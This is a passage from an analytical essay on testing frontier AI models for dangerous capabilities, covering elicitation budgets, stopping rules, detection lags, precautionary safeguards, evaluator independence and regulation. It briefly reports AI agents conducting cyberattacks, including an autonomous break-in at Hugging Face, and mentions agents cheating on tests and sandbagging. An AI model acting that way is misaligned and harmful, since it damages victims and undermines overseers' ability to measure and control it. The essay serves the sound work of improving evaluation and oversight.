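In November 2025, Anthropic announced that it had stopped what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI, as Smith (2025) reported in Fortune. Anthropic attributed the attack to a Chinese state-backed group that had misused Claude Code. Some security specialists were sceptical of Anthropic's claims, according to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic AI espionage disclosure*, which summarises an analysis by the consultancy Thoughtworks. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the claims because the story made its model look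 powerful.

Eight months later, Hugging Face reported that an autonomous AI agent had carried out an attack on its systems from end to end. This time the report came from the victim, and OpenAI soon confirmed it. The security firm Sysdig reported an AI-run ransomware attack the same month. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes further operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, though this is again Anthropic's own account.

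These events bear out the broader warning that agents could soon carry out most of an attack on a real company, though they don't settle how much of the November attack the AI ran. A security team that dismissed the warning in November and waited for better evidence would have lost about eight months, longer than the 4 to 7 month adaptation buffer AISI measured in cybersecurity.

### Does stronger elicitation raise false alarms?

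Larger budgets and more attempts reveal abilities that small tests miss, but they also give a faulty test more chances to record a false success. Suppose one system can do a task in 5% of attempts, and an automatic grader wrongly accepts 1% of attempts by another system that can't do it. With more attempts, both systems become more likely to have at least one recorded success.

| Number of attempts | Chance of at least one real success by the able system | Chance of at least one false success by the other |
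|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

With 100 attempts, the evaluator almost certainly detects the real ability but also has a 63% chance of crediting the other system with an ability it lacks. A person can catch this error with fairly little work by reading the accepted attempts, because the other system averages only one in 100. In hacking tests, an agent usually has to retrieve a hidden piece of text, which is hard to do by luck. It may still cheat, so evaluators need to check how it got the text.

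Extra training is a riskier form of elicitation because a model trained on tasks much like those in the test may learn the format or particular tricks and score well without being able to do the real job. Evaluators can check for this by testing the model on different tasks held back from training, or on real work.

A strong test can also cause a false alarm when readers misinterpret an accurate result. An agent that completes a task with a $20,000 budget and feedback carefully designed by an expert has the capability under those conditions, but someone who reads only that "AI can do it" may expect anyone with a chatbot to be able to do the same. Kapoor and colleagues recommend reporting success rates for a given budget alongside the best result, which makes this mistake less likely.

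Stronger elicitation mostly reduces misses, provided that evaluators read the successful attempts and publish the test conditions. The biology case supports this. Forecasts overestimated the beginners because question-based tests left out laboratory work, not because evaluators had tried too hard to get good answers out of o3. A weaker test of the same kind would also have left it out.

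## How much testing is enough

No amount of testing can prove that a system lacks a capability, so evaluators always stop with some doubt. They can decide when to stop by comparing the cost of a little more testing with the losses it is likely to prevent.

### A rule for when to stop

Suppose an evaluator has a cheap test for a dangerous capability and is considering a fuller one. Let p be the chance that the system has the capability, d the fuller test's detection rate minus the cheap test's, and H the preparedness cost of a miss after subtracting what people would have spent on preparing. The fuller test prevents that loss only if the system has the capability and the extra testing reveals it, so it saves p·d·H on average.

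The added testing costs c, which includes staff time and an allowance for accidents. If the system lacks the capability, which has a probability of 1 − p, the fuller test may also raise a false alarm. Let f be the added chance of a false alarm in that case and A its cost, such as the price of safeguards nobody needed. Further testing is worthwhile as long as

p·d·H > c + (1 − p)·f·A.

The evaluator should redo the sum before each addition, because d usually shrinks as testing goes on.

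### A worked example

In AISI's example, a model's success rate rises from 5% with 2 million tokens to 30% with 50 million. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 1 − 0.95⁵ = 23% on the small budget and 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83% on the large one. The larger budget adds about 61 percentage points, so d is 0.61.

AISI's runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 each. At the same price per token, a 2-million-token attempt costs 40 cents, so five large attempts cost $48 more than five small ones. Leaving false alarms aside, the larger budget is worth the extra cost if p·H is more than $48 ÷ 0.61, or about $79. A one-in-a-thousand chance of missing a capability that would cause $100,000 of avoidable harm meets that condition, since p·H is then $100.

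If the fuller test also needs new tasks that cost $2 million to build, roughly the price of the laboratory trial with beginners, the break-even value of p·H rises to about $3.3 million. To justify the test, the miss would have to cost at least $33 million if p is 10%, or $330 million if p is 1%. If the evaluator can use the same tasks on ten models, the break-even value falls to about $330,000 per model.

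False alarms can cost more than tokens. Suppose p is 10%, a false alarm costs $5 million, and the longer runs raise the chance of one by two percentage points. The expected cost of false alarms is then 0.9 × 0.02 × $5 million = $90,000, and the break-even p·H rises from $79 to about $149,000. If somebody could cut the added risk to 0.2 points by reading the successful runs for a few days, the expected cost would fall by about $81,000. When runs are cheap, paying for careful reading may therefore do more good than paying for more tokens.

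The rule also determines how many times to repeat a test. If each attempt costs $10 and has a 30% chance of detecting a capability the model has, the sixth attempt adds 5 percentage points to the chance of detection, and the twentieth adds only 0.03. An evaluator who puts p·H at $10,000 should stop after 16 failed attempts, and one who puts it at $1 million should stop after 29. This hundredfold difference in p·H changes the cost of testing by only $130, so evaluators don't need a precise value of H to decide how often to repeat a cheap test, though they do need one to decide whether to build an expensive test.

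### Longer attempts or more of them

The evaluator could make 125 small attempts for the $50 that five large ones cost. If each small attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 99.8%, compared with 83% for the five large attempts.

However, a 5% success rate can also mean that the model always solves one task in 20 and never solves the others on that budget. Repeating the short attempts would then reveal nothing new. AISI found that models solved about 8% of its tasks only with more than 10 million tokens, which suggests that some tasks are never solved on a small budget. If an evaluator thinks the two explanations are equally likely, 125 short attempts have about a 50% chance of detecting the capability, so five long ones are the better choice. If the agent has already succeeded once on the small budget, many short attempts are better.

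### When a test is worth nothing

In economics, the value of information is how much better a decision is expected to turn out with the information than without it. If every possible finding would lead to the same decision, that value is zero.

Suppose a developer can spend $10 million on safeguards that would prevent $100 million of harm if a model has a certain capability. Missing the capability then costs a net $90 million (H), and adding needless safeguards costs $10 million (A). Without a test, the developer should add the safeguards if the probability that the model has the capability (p) is above 10%, because the expected harm is then greater than the cost of preventing it.

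| Chance that the capability is present | Best choice without a test | Value of a perfect test |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | No safeguards | $0.9 million |
| 10% | Either | $9 million |
| 50% | Safeguards | $5 million |
| 90% | Safeguards | $1 million |

The test is most valuable when the developer is most undecided about adding safeguards. If the capability is 50% likely to be present, the developer would add the safeguards anyway, so the test can't prevent a miss. It can only save the $10 million cost of the safeguards if the capability turns out to be absent.

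An imperfect test is worth nothing if its result wouldn't change the developer's decision. Suppose p is 50% and the developer runs the five large attempts, which detect the capability 83% of the time. A success confirms the need for safeguards. If all five attempts fail, p falls to 14%, which is still above 10%, so the developer should add safeguards either way. The same five attempts would be well worth $50 to a developer who started at 5% and planned to do nothing. The decision rule above therefore applies to developers who will not prepare unless a test result justifies it.

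A test can also lose its value if nobody acts on the result. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people may misunderstand an accurate result or override it for other reasons. A developer set on releasing a model by Friday gains nothing from a test that finishes on Thursday, but the result could still be useful to a hospital or a bank. To estimate a test's total value, evaluators should count everyone whose decisions it might change, including people outside the company if the developer publishes the result in time for them to use it.

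### A model of detection lags

The rule treats detection as a single event, but AI systems keep improving and evaluators keep testing. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models how far the tests fall behind the systems' capabilities.

In one model of testing, dangers lie on a single scale from mild to severe. A system's true level is y_t, which the evaluators can't see. Their estimate, ŷ, is the highest level at which any test detects danger. Tests for levels above the true one never detect danger, so the estimate may be too low but never too high. The sensitivity r(u) is the rate at which tests detect danger at level u.

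Imagine cutting the scale into very thin slices of width Δ. The tests in the slice at level u detect danger with a probability of about r(u)·Δ and miss it with a probability of 1 − r(u)·Δ. The estimate is no higher than ŷ only if every slice between ŷ and the true level produces a miss. Multiplying all those probabilities together, and letting the slices become infinitely thin, gives

F(ŷ) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from ŷ to y_t.

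F(ŷ) is the probability that the estimate is at or below ŷ. If the sensitivity is a constant k, the probability of still having missed a threshold when the true level is a distance x beyond it is e^(−kx). This probability falls to one half at x = ln 2/k, or about 0.69/k, so doubling the sensitivity halves that distance. The average gap between the estimate and the true level settles at 1/k.

Bova and colleagues illustrate this with a scale from 0 to 10, a danger threshold at 5, and systems that climb one level per period. Their results imply sensitivities of 2 and 0.5. In the second pair of cases, sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, which could happen if evaluators ran out of money for harder tests.

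| Sensitivity of the tests | Chance of never detecting the crossing | Average lag when they do detect it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 throughout | Almost zero | 0.5 periods |
| 0.5 throughout | Just under 10% | 1.5 periods |
| 2 up to level 6, then 0.1 | About 10% | Just under 0.5 periods |
| 0.5 up to level 6, then 0.1 | 40% | 1.27 periods |

In the last row, the average lag falls from 1.5 periods to 1.27 without the harder tests only because it leaves out the crossings that the remaining tests never detect. Anyone who judges an evaluation programme by how quickly it found capabilities will likewise overlook the ones it missed.

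Evaluators can also use the model to calculate how sensitive tests must be to leave some lead time. Suppose the scale counts doublings of the time horizon for hacking. At AISI's February estimate of 4.7 months per doubling, a four-month adaptation buffer covers 0.85 doublings. For a 90% chance of detecting a capability before that buffer ends, k must be at least ln 10 ÷ 0.85, or about 2.7 per doubling. With a seven-month buffer, about 1.5 is enough.

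Bova and colleagues also consider how to divide a fixed budget. Evaluators who test only slightly beyond what systems can currently do will fall further behind, because each estimate builds on earlier ones that were already too low. If they test only for a distant threshold, they can't see systems approaching it and may have no response ready. Bova and colleagues recommend spending on both. They also warn that early funding can make tests accurate for a while, so that people become confident they understand the dangers just before the money runs out and accuracy falls.

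Nobody can yet estimate the formula's inputs with much confidence. Bova and colleagues looked at evaluations by Apollo Research and METR and found the sensitivities too difficult to work out. Real dangers also don't fit neatly on one scale, and the model excludes false alarms, which real tests produce.

The model also treats misses at different levels as independent. If all the tests use the same small token budget or the same poor scaffold, they will tend to fail together. The chance of missing a threshold is then higher than the formula gives, and adding tests of the same kind helps less.

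### Why the method of scoring matters

*On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) simulates what happens when evaluators can't afford a full evaluation. The simulation uses METR's data, in which time horizons double about every seven months and a task that takes a human twice as long costs about twice as much to run. A full evaluation at any date includes tasks ranging from those a system completes 90% of the time to those it completes 10% of the time. When money is short, the evaluators drop the hardest tasks first.

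If costs double with each doubling of task length, the longest doubling accounts for more than half the total cost, so skipping it is a tempting way to save money. The capability threshold in the simulation is a time horizon of 2^20 seconds, or about 12 days of continuous work, which would take a person working 40 hours a week about seven weeks.

Bova compares two ways of scoring the same attempts. In one, evaluators add up the success rates at each difficulty level, giving harder levels more weight. In the other, which METR uses for its time horizons, they fit an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the results and find the task length at which success falls to 50%. With the weighted score, budget cuts caused long lags, and after larger cuts evaluators often had not detected the crossing by the end of the simulation in 2030. The fitted curve produced no such lag.

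Suppose a system succeeds 95%, 88%, 73%, 50% and 27% of the time on tasks of difficulty 1 to 5. If each success counts in proportion to difficulty, the system scores 8.25 out of 15. Without the two hardest tasks, its score falls to 4.9 and even a perfect system could get only 6, so no system can reach a threshold of 8.25. An evaluator can still fit a curve to the remaining three success rates and infer that the rate will fall to 50% at about difficulty 4.

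The simulation favours the fitted curve because the simulated systems' success rates follow a curve of exactly that shape. Bova gave them all the same slope, although the slopes in METR's data vary a good deal. The method also needs some failures, and the best models AISI tested rarely failed without AISI's small token cap. If the cap causes the failures, the curve will extrapolate from results that understate what the models can do. Fitting a curve is a good way to cope with missing hard tasks, but it doesn't make up for poor elicitation.

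### Stopping at the lowest cost per success

Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* recommends reporting the expected cost of one success alongside the success rate. In one of its tests, a model exploited a misused encryption method in only 1.7% of attempts, but each attempt cost $3.81, so a success cost an average of $224. In another, the model moved through a network and exploited a recently published flaw in 4.16% of attempts, at $965 per success. Many criminals could afford either attack, even at these low success rates.

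AISI and Irregular suggest using the cost per success to set the token budget. This cost first falls and then rises as the budget grows, so evaluators can stop near its lowest point, which is roughly where an economical attacker would stop.

Choosing the budget with the lowest cost per success makes sense when attackers have many possible targets and can try again cheaply, but it is a poor rule when one rare success matters. In the worked example, a success costs about $8 on the small budget (40 cents ÷ 5%) and $33 on the large one ($10 ÷ 30%). An evaluator following this rule would choose the small budget and miss any task that needs more than 2 million tokens. An attacker who wants to get into one particular bank would be willing to pay the extra $25.

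Until an attempt succeeds, the cost per success is undefined, so evaluators have no low point to look for. They can instead estimate a minimum cost from the money already spent. After n failures in a row, the highest plausible success rate is about 3/n, so a success probably costs at least a third of the total spent. To be 95% confident that a success costs more than $1,000 on average, an evaluator has to spend about $3,000 without one, for example on 300 attempts at $10 each. This applies only to the setup tested.

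Irregular adds that attackers may have better tools than the evaluators, so the limit should include a margin. An attack that costs $500 today might also cost $50 in a year. Cost doesn't matter much to a state that will lose its access to the target after one detected attempt, because it needs a high chance of success in very few tries.

### Cheaper ways to find the same capability

An evaluator can screen systems with a small-budget test and save the large-budget test for doubtful cases, but this works only if the screen rarely misses a capable system. If p starts at 10%, five failures on the small budget lower it only to 7.9%, while five failures on the large budget lower it to 1.8%. A screen should therefore be easy to trigger, even if this causes some false alarms, because the large-budget test can correct them. Partial progress, such as completing half the steps of an attack, is a better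 trigger than complete success. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls for research into efficient ways to infer rare or suppressed capabilities, which would make better screens possible.

AISI suggests another option, which is to test at small token budgets and extrapolate to larger ones instead of paying for the larger runs. In the worked example, each doubling of the budget adds 5.4 points, so an evaluator could in principle measure success at 2 and 4 million tokens and predict the result at 50 million. But with 100 attempts, sampling error in the slope alone would leave the predicted success rate anywhere from about 10% to 50%. That range is too wide for a safety decision, though it is good enough to show that a longer run is worth paying for.

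Evaluators can also prioritize the capabilities with the shortest lead time. Suppose two tests cost the same and are equally likely to find something. One is for a hacking skill that criminals will be able to download in five months, and the other is for a bookkeeping skill that firms will take years to adopt. Finding out three months late could use up most of the time defenders have to prepare but almost none of the time bookkeepers have, so H is much larger for the hacking skill.

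CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* offers a way to estimate that difference by considering what a particular person would still lack with the model's help. A hacker can carry out most of an attack through a computer, while someone who wants to make a virus also needs materials and laboratory skill. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for producing a virus, but they would still need the materials and skill to carry it out. These obstacles reduce H for beginners, but not for a well-equipped laboratory that has already overcome them.

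### When the numbers are guesses

Nobody can measure p or H for a capability that no system has shown before, but evaluators can check whether their decision would change across the values they consider plausible. In the worked example, a $48 test is worth running under almost any assumptions, while the case for a $2 million test depends on which values they choose.

Extreme harms make it harder to decide how much to test. If a capability could do $10 trillion of damage, even a one-in-a-million chance gives a p·H of $10 million, enough to justify almost any single test. The same reasoning would justify a test for every other imaginable catastrophe, and the evaluator would soon run out of money. It is more sensible to fix a total budget and rank the tests by p·d·H ÷ c. An error that affects every estimate equally, such as overstating all the harms tenfold, then leaves the ranking unchanged.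 Irregular similarly argues that spending on evaluation should be proportional to the possible damage.

Using averages also involves an unstated choice about fairness and risk. A 1% chance of losing $1 billion has the same expected cost as a certain loss of $10 million, but a government may reasonably pay more to avoid the first. It can give extreme losses extra weight in H, as long as it does the same for severe harms from acting too soon, such as keeping a useful medical tool from patients.

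The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the same difficulty for policymakers as an evidence dilemma, in which they must choose between acting too early and acting too late. In the terms used here, acting without evidence risks (1 − p)·A and waiting risks p·H. More testing can reduce both risks, but it takes time, and policymakers are still either acting or waiting while it continues.

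The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes two kinds of policy that may ease the dilemma. The first requires safeguards when new evidence of danger appears, so if testing misses a capability, the model is released without them. The second requires a developer to provide evidence of safety before release, and finding nothing in weak tests is not enough.

### Acting as if the threshold had been crossed

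In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3, although it had not determined that the model needed them. The relevant threshold concerned help with biological and similar weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* at the time allowed the company to release a model if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the threshold or if the stronger safeguards were in place.

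Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains the decision. Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier model, was far enough below the threshold. Opus 4 did clearly better on related tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried before, so Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 needed the protections. Anthropic also wanted to have them working before they became essential, and to improve them through use.

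The protections included more than 100 security controls against theft of the model, as well as classifiers, which are separate AI models that block dangerous requests to the main model and dangerous answers from it. Anthropic expected the classifiers to block some legitimate requests and to add moderately to computing costs. It kept testing and said it might remove or adjust the protections if Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold.

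OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025, when it treated its web-browsing ChatGPT Agent as having "High" biological and chemical capability without definitive evidence that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm (*ChatGPT Agent System Card*, 2025). Under that rating, the agent had to refuse suspicious requests, and experts reviewed the ones its systems flagged, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI gave GPT-5 the same rating, also without definitive evidence. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that by December, OpenAI was planning as though every new model might reach the High level for hacking too, after scores on one set of hacking exercises rose from 27% in August to 76% in November.

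These decisions fit the earlier calculation, in which a developer should add safeguards once p is high enough to justify them and keep them until a test is good enough to bring p back down. Testing can continue in the meantime, and a missed capability does much less harm while the safeguards are in place. The laboratory trial that found no significant benefit for beginners from mid-2025 models does not show that the precautions were unnecessary. The trial was small and came after the decisions, and a precaution can be sensible even if the danger turns out to be absent.

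### A precaution confirmed within a month

OpenAI's Astra is a clearer test of the approach. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached the company's "Critical" level for hacking. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring the model wherever it worked as an agent.

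On September 1, after further evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the threshold. If OpenAI had waited for that confirmation, it would have worked on a highly capable hacking model under the older rules for 25 more days. OpenAI released the model with stronger protections two days after the confirmation, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the burden of this caution: a two-week pause in one kind of training for its newest models, a hold on its largest planned training run, and monitoring that used about 20% as much computation as the monitored work. Only part of this burden resulted from the Astra decision, because the company was also responding to its models' break-in at Hugging Face. A false alarm would have caused the same delays.

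### What the frameworks now require

By February 2026 Anthropic had found its thresholds much harder to apply than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials were too slow to settle the question. Anthropic (2026) calls this the "zone of ambiguity". The company had added safeguards to its own models in such cases, but found that uncertainty about the risk was a weak argument for action by other companies or governments.

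The same problem arose with AI research. In February, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the company's threshold for automating AI research, but noted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, still has capability thresholds but no longer relies on fixed safety levels for future models. Anthropic promises to maintain protections at least as strong as those for Opus 4. It recommends that any AI developer whose model reaches a threshold make a strong argument that the model won't make catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic must also publish a report every three to six months that explains its evidence, the remaining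 risk and whether the benefits justify that risk.

This gives evaluators more freedom to use whatever evidence is available, but it leaves more to the company's judgement. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the policy institute GovAI, welcomes the reports for their transparency but notes that they still depend largely on what the company says about itself. It also raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

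OpenAI still used its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), last updated in April 2025, when it assessed Astra. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, the company said it would revise the framework to cover training as well as release, since a model can do damage before any customer uses it.

Treating a threshold as crossed works best when the safeguards are a small burden compared with the harm. Anthropic found its 2025 protections manageable, but it doubts that, acting alone, it could meet the requirements for much more capable models. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND that describes the highest standard of security against theft as "currently not possible". A developer can't adopt a safeguard that isn't yet possible, so its main alternative is to hold the model back. A false alarm then has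 far more serious consequences, so the developer needs a much better estimate of p before it decides.

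## Who pays for testing and who bears the cost of a miss

A developer pays the full cost of a $2 million laboratory trial, but if it skips the trial and misses a dangerous capability, most of the harm falls on people who had no say in the decision. Economists call such harm to others an externality, and they expect companies to spend too little on preventing it.

### What a developer stands to gain or lose

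Suppose a developer bears only a share s of the preparedness cost H. Leaving false alarms aside, a fuller test is worthwhile for society if p·d·H > c, but for the developer only if p·d·s·H > c. In the earlier example, a test that needed $2 million of new tasks broke even when p·H reached about $3.3 million. A developer that bears a tenth of H would break even only when p·H reached about $33 million. If p·H falls between those two figures, the test is worthwhile for society, but the developer has no financial reason to pay for it.

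The gap hardly matters when tests are cheap. The $48 of extra tokens broke even at a p·H of $79. For the same developer, that threshold rises to $790, which any serious danger would easily exceed. The shortfall should therefore be worst for new tasks, very long runs and trials with human volunteers. Apollo Research estimated in 2024 that running evaluations is often about 10% of the total effort and cost, so a company that only runs existing tests avoids most of the expense.

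Finding a capability can also cost the developer money. If H is $100 million and the developer bears a tenth of it, detection saves the developer $10 million. But if the finding delays a release and costs the developer $15 million in sales, the developer ends up $5 million worse off and would rather not run the test, even if it were free. Apollo Research expected developers in this position to criticise the tests, question their legitimacy or, in extreme cases, go to court.

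Independent evaluators have a free-rider problem. Once they publish a result, a hospital that paid nothing can use it as easily as one that helped fund it, so each hospital has a reason to let others pay.

### Surprises and publicity

Developers also suffer some losses themselves when testing misses a capability. After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI had to pause work and delay a release. Lawsuits could make developers bear more of the harm. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants companies to remain liable even when they comply with safety rules, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. But a claimant usually has to show who caused the damage. That may be possible for a bank that traces a break-in to a particular model, but not for a school leaver who can't find a junior job.

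Developers also gain from impressive results. A model that can break into a network can probably program well, and customers pay for programming. Leicht argues that developers encourage alarming findings by choosing which evaluators get access and which results to feature at a model's release. In the example above, publicity worth more than $5 million would make the developer want the finding after all. But publicity would give developers little reason to look for duller abilities, such as writing court claims, that could still cause trouble. It also encourages exaggeration, because it rewards a single spectacular success, however rare.

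I expect developers to look hard for abilities that sell, and to be slower to conclude that a model has crossed a threshold that creates obligations. A recent case fits the second expectation. In the public version of an August 2026 report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it said that a speedup of more than 2 was plausible, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

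This is one case, and the private estimate was uncertain. Anthropic and OpenAI have added costly safeguards before their tests confirmed that a model needed them. A company that cared only about its own costs would probably not have done so. The externality is a reason to expect pressure towards too little testing, but some developers resist that pressure.

### What outside evaluators give up for access

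Outside evaluators don't lose sales when they find a capability. But they can't test an unreleased model unless its developer lets them, and the developer can set conditions.

Some of those conditions have improved since the complaints about testing periods of a few days. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR was getting access similar to an employee's. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's first assessment under this arrangement took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff about eleven weeks. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months.

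Earlier access matters as much as longer access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing the finished model shortly before release could not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development. But OpenAI gives each assessor only what its study needs. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

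Independence is harder to arrange. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR took no payment for its assessment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR had disclosed the social ties itself. The objection about access would hold even without those ties, because an evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to be lenient.

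Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that nobody has settled who should pay for testing. Anthropic and Accenture, a consultancy, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up embedded evaluation. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has its own interests. Philanthropic funding has drawbacks too. Leicht notes that the donors behind many evaluation groups also fund policy organisations that campaign for compulsory evaluations, and that opponents can portray this as a scheme to create business for the evaluators.

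Evaluators can be funded by developers and remain independent if the developers can't choose or dismiss them. American national banks pay fees to a federal regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which employs the examiners and decides where to send them. A similar fee would make AI developers pay for more of the testing while someone else chose the evaluators. The fee would have to be required by law, because a developer could stop paying a voluntary one after a bad result.

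Evaluators also accept limits on what they can publish. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers go faster, which is a fair concern. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether the findings depended on that material.

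Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI is similar. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learns in conversation with an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can also report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Readers then know that evidence is missing but can't judge whether it would have supported the conclusion.

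### How hard the rules make evaluators try

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that developers' own policies include evaluations meant to elicit a model's full capabilities. This is a good aim, but it works poorly as a rule because no evaluator can prove that they have elicited everything.

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice comes closer to a usable standard. Developers that sign it promise "state-of-the-art" elicitation that reduces the risk of missing capabilities, including through sandbagging. Their elicitation must at least match the effort realistic misusers could make and the tools and scaffold the model would have in its expected use. This is close to defining a capability as what those misusers could get the model to do. Evaluators must also have enough computation for long and repeated runs, and enough time, such as 20 business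 days.

Signatories must also have "adequately qualified" independent evaluators test the model. The main exceptions are for models about as safe as one already assessed and for developers that searched properly and found nobody suitable. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act itself is binding, so a developer that doesn't sign has to show compliance some other way. What counts as "state-of-the-art" depends on what other evaluators do, which is a weakness. If they all use small token budgets, a small budget may satisfy the Code and still miss many of the model's capabilities.

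California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. Its most extensive requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that covers how they test for catastrophic capabilities and use outside evaluators. When they release a new model, they must summarise their risk assessments and explain how much outside evaluators were involved. The law sets no minimum token budget or elicitation standard, and a company could comply while reporting that outside evaluators did very little. Penalties go up to $1 million per violation, which is less than some of the tests described earlier cost.

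The newest American commitments are even vaguer. According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, six companies have until December 31, 2026, to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety," form internal safety teams, and announce a process for introducing technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are to follow by January 31, 2027. The pledges are voluntary, and Stan notes that no date has been set for the auditors to finish. A company could meet the deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract, before any testing begins.

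Even a compulsory test can have little force. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed framework under which CAISI would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so the rule's strength would depend on CAISI's staff and equipment. The institute suggests that government assessors could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch, since there are only roughly five frontier developers to cover.

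### Mandatory testing and "regulatory capture"

On November 30, 2026, Amodei proposed going much further. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists testing and auditing among five principles for legislation. According to Parekh's summary, government agencies, or outside groups they license, would test frontier models for dangers including biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. The government could block a training run as well as a release, through a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

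When testing is voluntary, a developer that spends an extra month on it may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. A law requiring both to take the extra month would remove that disadvantage. It would also end evaluators' reliance on developers' goodwill.

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's biggest companies shape its rules to suit themselves. He argued that the rules impose fixed costs "that big labs can absorb" but don't work for the many small custom models businesses use (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). Some people outside the administration share this suspicion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026), who favours regulating AI, had already objected to letting the industry police itself and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed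 to slow.

Sacks is right about fixed costs. A $2 million trial is a minor expense for a company that spends billions on computing, but it could ruin a start-up. Anthropic's *third party testing* similarly warns that requiring too broad a set of tests would increase the burden of regulation and the risk of regulatory capture. But these are reasons to limit who must be tested, and Amodei's testing proposal concerns frontier models, not every company's custom chatbot. SB 53 already limits its main duties by revenue and computing power.

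Such limits leave a gap, because a small company can adapt a capable open-weight model and remove its safeguards. Testing the original model after similar modifications through further training would cover part of the gap without making every company that adapts it pay for testing. Developers could also share the cost of building evaluation tasks, with smaller ones paying less.

Whether the proposal is good depends more on who would write the tests and license the testers than on Amodei's motives. If the largest developers had those roles, they could choose tests that suit their own models, and Sacks's accusation would be much stronger.

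### What to publish with a low score

Compulsory tests would do little for the public if readers kept mistaking low scores for low ability. Kapoor and colleagues want evaluators to report costs, along with the aims, human help and logs that most earlier trials left out. The token budget is the easiest detail to report, but McFadyen and colleagues found that it is usually missing.

A made-up example shows how little space the essentials take:

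> Working without human help, the agent failed all ten attempts at a simulated network attack. Each attempt had a budget of 50 million tokens and cost about $10. The agent was still completing more steps as its budget grew. We tried one scaffold and did not test whether the agent could trick employees into revealing passwords.

A security manager can tell from this that the true success rate could be as high as 26%, that a bigger budget might change the result, and that one common way into a company remains untested. The headline "AI fails hacking test" would support none of those conclusions. Evaluators can't control headlines, but they can put the budget in the same sentence as the score, so that journalists are less likely to leave it out. Plotting the score across budgets, as AISI recommends, is better still, because a single score doesn't show whether performance is flat or rising as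 the budget grows.

The full logs of a successful attack may contain instructions for repeating it, so evaluators may have to publish the conditions and success rate but withhold the method.

### Whom to tell first

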